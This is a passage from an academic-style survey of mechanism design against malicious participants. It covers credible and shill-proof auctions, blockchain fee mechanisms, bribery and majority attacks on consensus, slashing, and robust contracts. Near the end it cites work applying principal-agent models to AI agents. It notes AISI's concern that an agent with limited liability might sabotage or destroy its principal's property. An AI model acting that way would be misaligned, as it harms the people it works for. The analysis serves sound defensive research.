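Credibility can also conflict with privacy. A second-price auction needs only the second-highest value to set the price, and losing bidders may want to hide lower values from a seller they will meet again. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) shows that a seller who must not learn these values has to start by asking whether a bidder has the highest possible value. The seller can then learn from the answer how much the winner is willing to pay, early enough to manipulate the price.

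### Sealing the bids with cryptography

Ferreira and Weinberg get around the trilemma with a cryptographic commitment. Each bidder combines their bid with a random number to produce a code that reveals nothing about the bid. The bidder cannot later switch to a different bid without breaking the cryptography. In the first round, bidders send their codes to the auctioneer, who forwards them to everyone. In the second, bidders open their codes by revealing their bids and random numbers.

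This stops the auctioneer from making up a bid after seeing the others, but not from planting fake envelopes and deciding later which to open. Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1, while one who plants a fake bid of 2 and opens it only if the real bid is also 2 earns 1.5 on average. Cancelling the sale whenever an envelope stays unopened would prevent this, but then anyone could force a cancellation by submitting an envelope and never opening it.

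Ferreira and Weinberg instead fine anyone who leaves an envelope unopened, and the winner receives the fine. With a fine of 1, a seller who planted a fake bid of 2 and then meets a real bid of 1 earns nothing, because opening the envelope loses the sale and leaving it shut incurs a fine equal to what the sale brings in. Cheating now earns 1 on average, the same as honesty.

The fine that is needed depends on how likely very high values are.

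- If values have an upper limit, a fine above that limit always works. A much smaller fine, equal to the reserve, is enough if the distribution has a "monotone hazard rate". This means that as the price rises, bidders who are still willing to pay become no less likely to drop out at the next small increase.
- If very high values are somewhat more common than that, a larger fine can make the gain from cheating as small a fraction of revenue as the designer likes, but with several bidders it cannot always remove the gain.
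- If the chance that a bidder values the item at $x$ or more is $1/x$, however large $x$ is, no fine works. An honest seller earns 1 on average. A cheat can plant a ladder of fake bids that starts far above the fine, with each bid much higher than the last, and open only those below the real bid. Ten fake bids bring in at least 9.8 on average, and the seller hardly ever pays a fine.

The scheme works even if most of the bidders are fake. An auctioneer could defeat methods that rely on an honest majority by inventing a thousand bidders. However, the scheme slightly weakens the incentive guarantee. Honest bidding is best if the others are honest too, but it is no longer a dominant strategy, because a rival could decide whether to open an envelope after seeing everyone else's codes. In practice, bidders must also leave a deposit so that the fine can be collected from any who vanish.

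*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later work that extends the scheme to some sales with several winners. The extension doesn't work in general, but it does when the sets of bidders who can win together form a structure called a matroid, for example when the only restriction is a maximum number of winners.

### Sellers who bid in their own auctions

*Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) studies shill bidding, in which a seller poses as a bidder. The paper cites an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shills. It calls an auction weakly shill-proof if the seller cannot expect to profit from shill bids, and strongly shill-proof if the seller could not profit from them even if it knew every bidder's value.

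The ascending auction with an optimal reserve is only weakly shill-proof. A seller who knew that the top bidder valued the painting at 10 would bid it up to 9.99. Without the reserve, the auction isn't even weakly shill-proof, because the seller would use shill bids to create a reserve.

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. A shill bid ends the auction at once and leaves the seller with an unsold item, so even a seller who knows all the bidders' values gains nothing by placing one. Komo and colleagues prove that, among auctions in which everyone can see each action, the Dutch auction with a suitable reserve is the only optimal one that is strongly shill-proof. The Dutch auction is not strategy-proof, since bidders have to guess how long to wait.

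They also find a trilemma for the weaker standard: an optimal auction cannot be static, reward honest bidding whatever the others' values are, and be weakly shill-proof all at once. Designers have slightly more freedom here than with credibility, though, because an ascending auction can stop after enough rounds and finish with sealed second-price bids from the remaining bidders.

The choice of format therefore depends on what the seller is likely to know. The Dutch auction is safer if the seller may have learned the bidders' values. If the seller instead has private information about its own cost and talks to bidders one at a time, Banchio and colleagues find that the optimal Dutch auction may not be credible, while the ascending auction is. After earlier bidders have turned it down, the seller can secretly lower the reserve for the last bidder, who doesn't know that nobody else is left.

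### Selling space in a block

A blockchain adds transactions to its ledger in batches called blocks. A different computer, called the block producer or miner, may assemble each block. Space is limited, so users offer fees, and the producer in effect operates an auction. Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, points out that the producer has complete control over which transactions go into the block, can add fake ones at no cost, and can easily make side deals with users. But the network's software, not the producer, uses the block's contents to calculate what each user pays and what the producer receives. The designer can therefore drop the assumption that the producer fears detection and ask what it would do openly.

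The second-price rule does badly here because a block producer can collect more by adding a fake bid. Suppose a block has room for three transactions, each transaction pays the lowest bid included, and the top bids are 10, 8 and 3. An honest producer collects 9. If the producer replaces the third transaction with a fake one bidding 8, the two real users pay 8 each and the producer collects 16.

Researchers usually set three requirements for a transaction fee mechanism:

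- Users do best by bidding honestly.
- The producer does best by choosing transactions as the rules intend and adding no fakes.
- The producer and users cannot gain by colluding.

Until August 2021, the blockchain Ethereum used a first-price auction, which fails the first requirement. It then adopted EIP-1559, which requires every transaction to pay a base fee that the software calculates from earlier blocks alone. Blocks have a target size but can be up to twice as large. A block of the maximum size raises the next base fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and sizes in between have a proportional effect. The software destroys, or "burns", the base fee. Users can add a tip for the producer and cap their total payment.

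For example, suppose a user offers a tip of 2 with a cap of 30 when the base fee is 20. The user pays 22, of which the network burns 20 and the producer gets 2. If the transaction waits through three maximum-size blocks, the base fee rises to 28.48. The user then pays the cap of 30, and the producer gets 1.52. No producer can make the user pay more than 30, although it can leave the transaction out.

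Burning the base fee prevents the producer from secretly refunding part of it to users, because the producer never receives it. If the base fee of 20 went to the producer, a user who valued a transaction at only 15 could pay 20 and get 10 back in secret. The user would gain 5 and the producer 10, and the base fee would no longer keep out users who value a transaction at less than 20. Burning works only if the base fee is fixed in advance. If the network burned part of the bids in a first-price auction, users would bid almost nothing and pay the producer privately.

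Roughgarden compared several rules, including a version of EIP-1559 in which the software fixes the tip.

| Rule | Users bid honestly | Producer follows the rules | No gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price | Almost | No | Almost |
| EIP-1559 | Except in sudden congestion | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-1559 with a fixed tip | Yes | Yes | Except in sudden congestion |

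Congestion here means more users are willing to pay the base fee than the largest possible block can hold. Users then compete on tips to get in, and EIP-1559 becomes a first-price auction. Congestion is fairly rare. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, counted 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 that Ethereum produced in five weeks of early 2024, or about 2.3%.

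### Why no rule meets all three requirements

Chung and Shi (2021) proved in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that if blocks have a maximum size, no mechanism that ever confirms a transaction can both make honest bidding a dominant strategy and prevent profitable collusion between the block producer and a single user. This holds even for mechanisms that use randomness.

The proof for rules that involve no randomness has two steps, and the first shows that the producer must earn nothing. If honest bidding is a dominant strategy, a user whose transaction goes through pays the lowest bid that would have succeeded. Changing the bid without crossing this threshold makes no difference to the user, so it must not change the producer's revenue either, or the two would collude. Revenue also cannot jump at the threshold, because a user whose value is very close to it would lose almost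 nothing by bidding on the other side, and could do so for a share of the producer's gain. So no user's bid affects the producer's revenue, and lowering all the bids to zero one by one leaves it unchanged. Since nobody pays anything when every bid is zero, revenue must have been zero from the start.

For the second step, suppose that in some situation a bid of 5 succeeds. Then suppose so many users with a value of 6 join that they can't all fit into the block, and at least one is left out. The producer can tell this user to bid 5, replace the original bid with this one, and build the block as though the other newcomers did not exist. The user gets something worth 6 for at most 5, and the producer, who earns nothing in any case, loses nothing. The pair gains by colluding, so no bid can succeed.

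The first step doesn't depend on block size, so EIP-1559 would lose its good properties in quiet periods if it passed the base fee to block producers. Producers still receive a fixed reward for each block.

Chung and Shi's requirement is arguably too strong, because it also rules out coalitions profiting at the expense of other users. Roughgarden requires only that the producer and all the users together cannot take money from the system, for instance by avoiding the burn. Chung and colleagues proved that this weaker requirement does not help a mechanism that asks users to report their true values, if producers must also have no reason to cheat on their own.

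*A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) shows that, under a mild assumption about how ties are broken, any mechanism that is safe against a producer colluding with two users is safe against a producer colluding with any number of them. So wherever a large coalition could profit, a producer and at most two users could too, though perhaps with different bids. This responds to another objection, that users have little time to organize a large conspiracy when a new block appears every 12 seconds.

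### Ways around the theorem

Chung and Shi's theorem assumes that a fake bid costs nothing if it fails. On Bitcoin, nobody can withdraw a bid, so a fake one may succeed in a later block and cost its owner money. Chung and Shi use this in a "burning second-price auction". Suppose a block holds four bids, 10, 8, 5 and 3, and only the top two go through. Each pays 5, the highest losing bid. The producer receives the sum of the two losing bids, 8, and the network burns the other 2. A fake bid of 7 would raise the producer's income to 12 but could later cost it up to 7, so a producer that expects the full cost has no reason to add the fake. When the expected cost is lower or coalitions are larger, the auction must reject some of the top bids at random, and the number it accepts falls towards zero as fakes become cheaper.

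Tolerating small gains from cheating helps less. Shi, Chung and Wu (2022) prove in *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?* that if nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by cheating, the total benefit to everyone from a block of $k$ transactions is at most about $k^3\varepsilon$, however valuable the transactions are.

Their main proposal is to replace the single producer with a committee that runs the auction jointly on encrypted bids, using methods like those for replacing a mediator. The second step of the proof relied on the producer ignoring some bids, which the committee's members cannot do. A mechanism can then satisfy all three requirements with blocks of limited size, as long as the coalition includes only one user. If it includes two, no useful mechanism can satisfy them. The committee earns nothing from fees in either case.

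Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, therefore accept that some coalitions will profit, but they try to protect everyone else. They require that nobody can harm an honest participant without also losing something. This rules out an attack possible in second-price auctions, where a losing bidder raises the winner's price at no cost to itself. With a single producer, a mechanism can have any three of the following but not all four: honest bidding by users, an honest producer, positive revenue for the producer, and this protection against a producer who colludes with one user. A committee can achieve all four if fewer than half of its members are corrupt, but only by leaving some decisions to chance.

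The protection works only against attackers who are unwilling to lose anything. Under EIP-1559, a producer can keep a particular transaction out of a block by giving up its tip, which was 2 in the example above.

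## Bribes from outside and the price of an attack

A designer can set a mechanism's payments so that participants do best by being honest, but cannot stop outsiders from offering payments of their own. Bribery takes less organisation than a bidding ring, because the people being bribed need not know or trust one another. It can also be cheap, since a promise of money can change what people do even if the briber never has to pay.

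### Promises that are never paid

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who cannot change a game's rules or fine anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. In its example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service. A user alone on the fast service gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half as much. It is an equilibrium for either user to take the fast service while the other takes the slow one, but they may fail to coordinate and both choose the fast one.

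Suppose the outsider promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and promises user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now best for user 1 whatever user 2 chooses, giving 13 instead of 4 if user 2 chooses the fast service and 6 instead of 2 if user 2 chooses the slow one. The slow service is best for user 2, giving 4 instead of 3 if user 1 chooses the fast service and 12 instead of 6 if user 1 chooses the slow one. User 1 therefore chooses the fast service and user 2 the slow one, so the outsider owes nothing.

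If the outsider wants the players to choose the actions $z$, the least it must pay is

$$k(z) = \sum_{i} \max_{x_i} \big( U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \big),$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff without any promises. This is the sum of what each player could gain by departing from $z$ alone. In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain that way, so the price is zero. An outsider can therefore turn any Nash equilibrium into a set of dominant strategies for free, provided that it can see what the players did and they believe it will pay. A designer could use this to make sure that players settle on the honest equilibrium when there are several.

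An attacker can use the same method. In the example, getting both users to choose the fast service costs 2, because each could otherwise gain 1 by switching. This cuts the service's value to them from 10 to 6. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues found in *Manipulation in Games* that a malicious outsider can often do damage that exceeds what it pays, and sometimes can do damage without paying anything.

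Outside bribes can undermine honest bidding even in a second-price auction. In the painting auction, where the bidders' values are 10, 8 and 5, it is also an equilibrium for the third bidder to bid 100 and the others to bid nothing, since outbidding the third would cost them 100. An outsider could promise the first two bidders 10 each if they bid nothing and the third does not bid 100, and promise the third more than enough to cover any loss from bidding 100. With both promises in place, these bids are dominant strategies. The painting goes to the bidder who values it least, at a price of zero, and the outsider pays nothing.

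### Bribing a vote for free

Blockchain software cannot observe facts about the outside world, such as who won an election. SchellingCoin was a proposal to have people vote on such facts and to reward those who vote with the majority. Voters who expect the others to vote honestly can then expect to earn the reward by voting honestly too. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to break this scheme and credits it to Andrew Miller. Suppose the reward is 1, and a briber promises 1.1 to anyone who votes falsely and ends up in the minority.

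| A voter's payoff | Most others vote honestly | Most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Vote honestly | 1 | 0 |
| Vote falsely, no bribe on offer | 0 | 1 |
| Vote falsely, bribe on offer | 1.1 | 1 |

With the bribe on offer, voting falsely is a dominant strategy. Voters don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the bribe compensates them if it fails. If they all care only about money, they all vote falsely and collect their usual reward for being in the majority. The briber then pays nothing, as the formula above implies, because a unanimous false vote was already an equilibrium without the bribe.

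The briber still has to convince voters that it could pay. With 101 voters, at most 50 can vote falsely and still lose, so the briber needs reserves of 55. It could rely on its reputation or a trusted third party, or put the money into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study bribery through such contracts, which are cheap and require no trust in the briber.

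There are several possible defences, but each depends on a further assumption.

- Voters could put down deposits, and those in the minority could lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is. With a deposit of 100, a false voter who narrowly loses is 101 worse off than an honest one, so the bribe has to exceed 101 and the briber's reserves have to exceed 5,050. This works only if nobody can credibly promise that much. A briber who can still pays nothing.
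- The next round of voting could decide who deserved the reward in this one, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later round as well. But Buterin points out that the briber could actually pay for one round in the distant future. Voters who expected this would have reason to go along with the lie in all the rounds before it.
- The voters could agree that 51 of them will vote honestly and 50 falsely, so that the truth wins and the 50 collect the bribe. However, honest voters who expect the truth to win without them would rather switch sides and get 1.1. The plan needs voters who can bind themselves to it.
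- A defender could offer bribes for honesty, a response that the forum post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* considers. But once the briber has made its offer, each of the 101 voters could gain 0.1 by abandoning an honest majority, so by Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula the defender has to pay 10.1. If the briber raises its offer to 2, the defender has to pay 101. The briber still pays nothing, because nobody takes up its offer.

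Some people will also vote honestly whatever they are paid. If 51 of the 101 voters do, the true answer wins and the briber may owe up to 55. But a scheme that relies on such a majority has little need for its rewards.

### What it costs to attack a blockchain

Buterin observes that Bitcoin has the same weakness. The first miner to solve a computational puzzle adds the next block to the ledger and receives a reward. If two versions of the ledger conflict, the one with more computing work behind it counts, and only the blocks in that version earn rewards. Miners therefore do best by working on the version they expect the majority to support. A briber could promise anyone who works on a fraudulent version slightly more than the usual reward if that version loses.

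Instead of paying bribes, an attacker can provide a majority of the computing power itself. In an attack known as double spending, it sends coins to an exchange, waits for the exchange to pay out dollars, and then publishes a longer version of the ledger in which the coins went elsewhere. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) calculates how much honest mining has to cost to make such an attack unprofitable.

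Let $p$ be the reward for a block, $N$ the amount of honest computing power, and $c$ the cost of running one unit of it for the time that a block takes. Anyone may start mining, so miners enter until there is no profit left:

$$N c = p .$$

An attacker who brings $A$ times as much computing power as the honest miners, for as long as they would take to produce $t$ blocks, pays $A N c\, t$. If a successful attack is worth $V$, deterrence requires this cost to exceed $V$. Replacing $Nc$ with $p$ gives

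$$p > \frac{V}{A\,t} .$$

For Bitcoin, Budish assumes that the exchange waits for six blocks before paying out and that the attacker spreads its payments over another six. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest computing power for about 14 blocks, so $A\,t$ is about 20, and the reward for each block has to be at least 5% of what an attacker could gain. Protection against an attack worth \$1 billion therefore costs \$50 million per block, or \$2.6 trillion a year at one block every ten minutes. Protection against an attack worth \$40 billion would cost the world's annual output. In the years before Budish wrote, the reward averaged about \$250,000 per block, which by this formula deters only attacks worth less than about \$5 million.

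The police can protect many banks at once, and the threat of prison deters robbers even when no officer is present. Miners, by contrast, protect the ledger only with the computing power they are running at the time. An attack may also cost much less than $A N c\, t$, because the attacker earns the rewards for the blocks in its own version of the ledger. Budish shows that these rewards cover the whole cost if the attacker is as efficient as honest miners, the puzzle does not get harder during the attack, and the currency keeps its value.

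Nobody has carried out such an attack on Bitcoin. Budish attributes this to miners' use of specialised chips that are useless for almost anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in the currency, the attacker's chips would lose their value too. Bitcoin's chips were worth about \$12.5 billion, roughly 2,500 times the \$5 million figure.

However, this protection depends on a collapse that would also ruin honest miners and everyone who holds the currency. The prospect of that collapse also gives some people a reason to attack, because they can bet on a fall in the price. In April 2024, traders on the major crypto exchanges held about \$24 billion in Bitcoin futures.

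Fear of a collapse also does little to stop small miners from taking bribes. A miner with a thousandth of the computing power loses from a collapse whether or not it joins the attack, but it receives the bribe only if it joins. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) argues that bribing many small miners can therefore cost far less than in Budish's analysis.

Attacks on smaller currencies provide some support for Budish's view that majority attacks are a practical danger, but they cast doubt on the idea that the fear of a collapse will prevent them. Double spending took \$18.6 million from users of Bitcoin Gold in May 2018 and \$5.6 million from users of Ethereum Classic on 1 August 2020. Attackers struck Ethereum Classic twice more that month. Its coins were worth \$860 million in total the day before the first attack and still \$760 million the day before the third.

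Reports of successful attacks need checking, though. In 2025 the mining pool Qubic claimed to control 51% of the mining power on Monero, another cryptocurrency. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) measured Qubic's share of the blocks and found that it never reached 51% over any full day or week.

Attackers can rent votes as well as computing power. In April 2022, someone took \$182 million from Beanstalk Farms, a project whose token holders controlled its funds by voting. The attacker borrowed enough money to hold a majority of the votes for a short time, and used those votes to transfer the funds to their own accounts. As in Budish's formula, the attacker had to pay only for temporary control.

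### Deposits that the software can destroy

Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake in September 2022. Participants called validators lock up some of the currency as a deposit and sign the blocks they accept. A block becomes final when validators with two thirds of all deposits have signed it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, validators with at least one third of the deposits must have signed both. Their signatures prove they did so, and the software can destroy only their deposits, a penalty called slashing.

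Slashing makes bribery much more expensive. In the vote on facts, the majority decides what is true, so liars keep their deposits if there are enough of them. But two conflicting signatures prove misconduct no matter how many validators took part. A briber therefore has to offer each validator more than its deposit, and may actually have to pay, unless there are enough guilty validators to block their own punishment.

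In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) asked when a system can make double spending expensive for the attacker without also harming honest participants. They found that the answer depends on the attacker's size, whether honest participants are always active, and whether message delays have a known limit.

If honest participants may come and go, as they can on Bitcoin, no system can do this against an attacker with half the resources. Suppose two groups of equal size, X and Y, each produce their own version of the ledger, as if neither had heard from the other. Y is honest and has heard nothing from X, but X is only pretending not to have heard from Y. When X publishes its version, newcomers see two groups that behaved the same way. Any rule that punished X would also punish it if X were honest and Y were the attacker.

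If messages can take arbitrarily long, an attacker with one third of the resources can get honest participants to accept conflicting transactions. Suppose two honest groups, X and Z, cannot reach each other, while a malicious group of the same size, Y, can reach both. Y tells each that it has heard nothing from the other. Both have to carry on without the missing group, so they accept conflicting transactions. By the time they discover this, Y has sold everything it owned, so no system can make the attack expensive at all, even by also harming honest participants.

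The third result is positive: slashing can work against any attacker with less than two thirds of the deposits, if honest participants with deposits are always active and delays have a known limit. An attacker with 60% might get two conflicting blocks accepted, but holders of at least 33.3% of all deposits must have signed both. Once those deposits are gone, the attacker has at most 26.7% of the original total and the honest participants have 40%, so they can agree on how to continue. An attacker with 70% could be left with 36.7% against the honest participants' 30%, and could prevent the punishment.

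The proof of guilt must also reach honest participants before the attacker can withdraw its deposit. Budish and colleagues achieve this with three rounds of voting on each block instead of the usual two, and a waiting period for withdrawals longer than the longest possible delay. Their results explain why Ethereum has a long waiting period, and why it gradually reduces the deposits of validators who appear to be inactive.

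### Attacks that leave no proof

Validators with more than a third of the deposits can also attack Ethereum by refusing to sign, which stops any block from becoming final. Nobody can prove that they did it on purpose, because their computers or connections might have failed, so the software takes their deposits only slowly. Budish calculates that this attack would cost 0.09% of the value of all honest deposits if it lasted a day, and 4.68% if it lasted a week.

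Requiring more signatures for each block would only shift the problem. If 90% of deposits had to sign, slashing could work against attackers with almost 90%, but anyone with slightly more than 10% could halt the system.

Researchers have found ways to prove guilt in some of these cases. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) gives a method for honest participants to jointly identify those who are stalling. The method works only if attackers control fewer than half of the participants and the network is reliable more than half of the time. According to *Vigil* (2026), when the network is less reliable than that, no proof exists that would convince a third party, but accusations can still help participants decide whom to watch or avoid.

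### Attackers who are willing to pay

Budish's condition compares the cost of an attack with its value $V$ to the attacker. If the attacker is a thief, the designer can estimate $V$ from the sums passing through the system. If the attacker is a hostile government or a competitor that wants the system to fail, $V$ may have little to do with those sums, and the designer can't be sure that any particular cost is high enough. The cost then limits how many attacks a given budget can buy, but it does not stop an attacker who thinks the damage is worth the money. Destroying the attacker's deposit also does not return the dollars that an exchange has already paid out.

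An attacker may also accept a loss now in order to gain later. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes attackers who take part in a system and reduce the other participants' income, even at some cost to themselves, until some of the others leave. Those who remain may then earn more, so the attacker could eventually profit. A majority attack also becomes cheaper. In Budish's formula, its cost $A N c\, t$ halves if half of the honest computing power leaves.

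Payments can do more against attackers who want money. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) proposes rewarding a conspirator who betrays the others. The conspirator pretends to join a double spend, collects the other members' conflicting signatures, and reveals them before the fraud is complete. The system pays the reward out of the others' deposits. If the reward is larger than a member's share of the stolen money, every member who cares only about money prefers to betray the rest.

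With $k$ participants who would cheat for money and $t$ malicious ones, this method prevents a double spend in a group of $n$ if

$$n > \max\!\left(\tfrac{3}{2}k + 3t,\; 2(k+t)\right).$$

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's method works even when message delays have no known limit. Budish and colleagues prove that no system in this setting can punish an attacker with a third of the resources. The two results are compatible because Budish and colleagues allow every member of the attacking group to be malicious, while Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that some can be bought. A group of 13 can withstand six participants who want money, but only four who want to do damage.

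## Unforeseen actions and penalties that do not deter

The attacks described so far use moves that a designer could have listed in advance, such as a second name or an outside payment, but often nobody can list every possible move. For example, someone hired to run a laboratory can sell its secrets or burn it down, and a contract that pays for discoveries may mention neither. Economists have studied how to design rules with so little knowledge, in a field called robust mechanism design, but most of that work does not deal with malice.

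### Robust to what?

*Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) calls a mechanism robust if it works whatever the participants believe about each other. The paper still assumes that participants have the kind of preferences the designer expects and that they play an equilibrium. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) traces the idea to the economist Robert Wilson, who complained in 1987 that game theorists assume too much to be common knowledge, "such as one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences".

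*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) gives an example of a mechanism that depends heavily on such knowledge. Two bidders have values between 0 and 1. Half the time the values are independent, and half the time they are identical, but each bidder knows only its own value. The seller asks both for their values and charges the higher bidder its full reported value. Each bidder must also accept a side bet, paying the seller 1 if the reports differ and receiving 1 if they match. An honest bidder wins the bet half the time, so it costs nothing on average, while a liar is certain to lose it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller collects the whole value of the item, 0.58 on average. A second-price auction with the best reserve brings in only 0.42.

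A bidder who thinks the chance of a match is 40% expects to lose 0.2 on the bet and will stay away. A malicious bidder can also use the bet to harm an honest rival, because reporting any false number makes both of them lose 1.

In this example, a seller who switches to the second-price auction because it works for any beliefs gives up more than a quarter of the revenue. The loss can be greater in other settings. Bergemann and Morris consider mechanisms in which each participant's strategy is best whatever types the others turn out to have, as long as the others follow their own strategies. They show that when participants know their own preferences exactly, this requirement amounts to requiring dominant strategies. In a vote among three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies again, and the result is dictatorship.

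The requirement is even harder to meet when one participant's information affects what the outcome is worth to another, as when rival oil companies have each surveyed part of the same field. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, prove that if each participant's information also has several dimensions, the only non-random rules that typically meet the requirement choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

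*Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely, 2007) gives one reason to use dominant-strategy auctions. Its seller knows how likely different values are, but not what the bidders believe, and judges each auction by its revenue under the beliefs that are worst for the seller. Under a regularity condition, no auction does better by this measure than the best dominant-strategy auction.

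In other settings, designers can protect themselves against unknown beliefs more easily. Carroll's survey adapts an example from Bergemann and Morris in which no dominant-strategy mechanism achieves the designer's goal, but a two-step procedure does. One participant narrows six outcomes to two, and another picks between them. The first participant's best choice depends on its beliefs about the second, but the final outcome is acceptable whatever those beliefs are. A more familiar example is approval voting with three options and suitable tie-breaking. If voters avoid strategies that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse, it never selects an option when another would be better for some voters and worse for none.

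None of this limits what a malicious participant can do. The second-price auction is robust in Bergemann and Morris's sense, but an attacker can still bid 100 just to spoil the sale. Carroll's survey treats Eliaz's work on faulty participants as a separate branch of the subject because it concerns how people behave rather than what they believe.

### Paying someone whose options are unknown

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a different kind of robustness, which comes closer to the problem of unforeseen actions. A principal hires an agent, who chooses an action that is costly to the agent and produces some output for the principal. The principal observes only the output, so the agent's pay can depend only on that. The principal knows at least one action that the agent could take, but there may be any number of others, and the principal judges each contract by the worst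 result it could lead to. An important restriction is that neither the agent's pay nor the output can fall below zero.

Suppose the principal pays the agent a share $a$ of the output, and the one known action produces $y$ at a cost of $c$. The agent can earn $ay - c$ from this action, and so will choose a different one only if it is at least as rewarding. If the other action produces $y'$ on average and costs $c'$, then

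$$a y' \;\ge\; a y' - c' \;\ge\; a y - c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y' \ge y - \frac{c}{a}.$$

The first step uses the assumption that no action has a negative cost. The principal keeps $1-a$ of the output and is therefore sure to receive, on average, at least

$$(1-a)\left(y - \frac{c}{a}\right).$$

Multiplied out, this is $y + c - ay - c/a$. It is largest when $a = \sqrt{c/y}$, where it equals $(\sqrt{y} - \sqrt{c})^2$.

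With $y = 100$ and $c = 25$, the best share is 0.5, and the guarantee is 25. The known action would earn the agent 25 after costs and the principal 50. In the worst case, the agent can produce slightly more than 50 without any effort, which earns the agent and the principal slightly more than 25 each.

| Agent's share | Principal's income from the known action | Principal's guaranteed income |
|---|---|---|
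| 0.26 | 74 | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 13.8 |

A principal who was certain the agent had no other options would pay a share just above a quarter. The agent would then be almost indifferent between working and not working, so it would prefer nearly any hidden shortcut to the known action.

Other kinds of contract can be easier to exploit. A bonus of 50 for producing at least 60 pays the agent as much for the known action as a half share does, but it guarantees the principal only 5. The agent might have a costless gamble that produces exactly 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise, which would leave the principal with about 5 on average after paying the bonus. Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best fixed share. This is because the principal can be sure only that the agent will earn at least a certain amount,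 and sharing the output ties the principal's income to the agent's.

The proof assumes that the principal settles on a single contract. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that choosing between shares at random always improves on the best single share, if that share is above zero. In the example, tossing a coin between 0.5 and 0.6 and telling the agent the result raises the guarantee from 25 to 26.25. Randomizing helps because no single set of hidden actions is worst for both shares. The worst case for a share of 0.5 is an action that produces 50 without effort, but an agent with a share of 0.6 would prefer the known action, which leaves the principal 40.

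The approach also extends to teams in which the members' actions may affect each other in any way. According to Carroll's survey, Tianjiao Dai and Juuso Toikka showed that the principal has no guarantee unless the members' payments rise and fall in a fixed proportion to one another. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the idea of unknown action sets to AI agents.

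### Sabotage

Now suppose a competitor offers the agent 50 to wreck the product. Honest work for a half share earns the agent 25 after costs, so the agent does better by taking the bribe. The principal can withhold wages but can't make them negative. The contract doesn't limit the principal's loss, because that loss depends on what the agent is able to destroy.

If only the output is at risk, the principal can respond by paying more. A share above 0.75 makes honest work worth more than 50 to the agent. In Carroll's model, a possible private gain of up to $b$ lowers the guarantee as much as adding $b$ to the cost of the known action would. With $b = 50$, the best share is about 0.87, and the guarantee falls from 25 to $(\sqrt{100} - \sqrt{75})^2$, or about 1.8. Once $b$ reaches 75, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll warns that the model is unsuitable when the agent might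 gain a lot from bad actions, such as by stealing all the output.

An agent that can also destroy the principal's existing property may have an incentive to do so even without a bribe. Suppose a costless gamble produces 100 slightly more than half the time, and otherwise destroys property worth 1,000. The agent receives half of any output and owes nothing if the gamble fails, so the gamble is worth slightly more to it than honest work. The principal loses about 475 on average. The agent has no wish to do harm, but it can disregard the harm because its liability is limited.

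A principal who knows the largest possible loss can still use Carroll's method by paying the agent a share of everything left intact, including the property that was there at the start. This is expensive. In the example, the best guarantee reaches zero when the agent could destroy 56.25. If the agent could destroy more than that, a principal who cares about the worst case should not hire the agent.

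The problem would disappear if the agent could bear the losses. The principal could then sell the agent the right to all the output for 75, the known action's value after its cost, and be sure of receiving 75. To bear the gamble's losses, the agent would also have to be able to pay for 1,000 worth of damage.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists the gap as an open problem in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda. AISI notes that Carroll's result assumes there is no action "(like corporate sabotage) which could severely harm the principal", and that this assumption is unsafe for AI agents. It asks which mechanism is best when reducing the chance of harm also makes the agent less useful to the principal.

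### When a threat has no force

Most legal systems deal with sabotage by punishing it afterwards. If an offender gains $G$ compared with behaving honestly, and faces a penalty $F$ with probability $q$, the threat deters an offender who cares only about money when

$$qF > G .$$

The agent in the example gains 25 by accepting the competitor's bribe. If the principal detects one case of sabotage in ten, the penalty has to exceed 250 to deter it. When detection is difficult, a designer can in principle make up for it with a larger penalty.

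This stops working when the offender can't pay. An offender with assets of $A$ can expect to lose at most $qA$, however large the official penalty. An agent who owns 100 is deterred only if the principal detects more than a quarter of cases. An agent who owns 20 would accept the bribe even if detection were certain, unless there were another punishment, such as prison.

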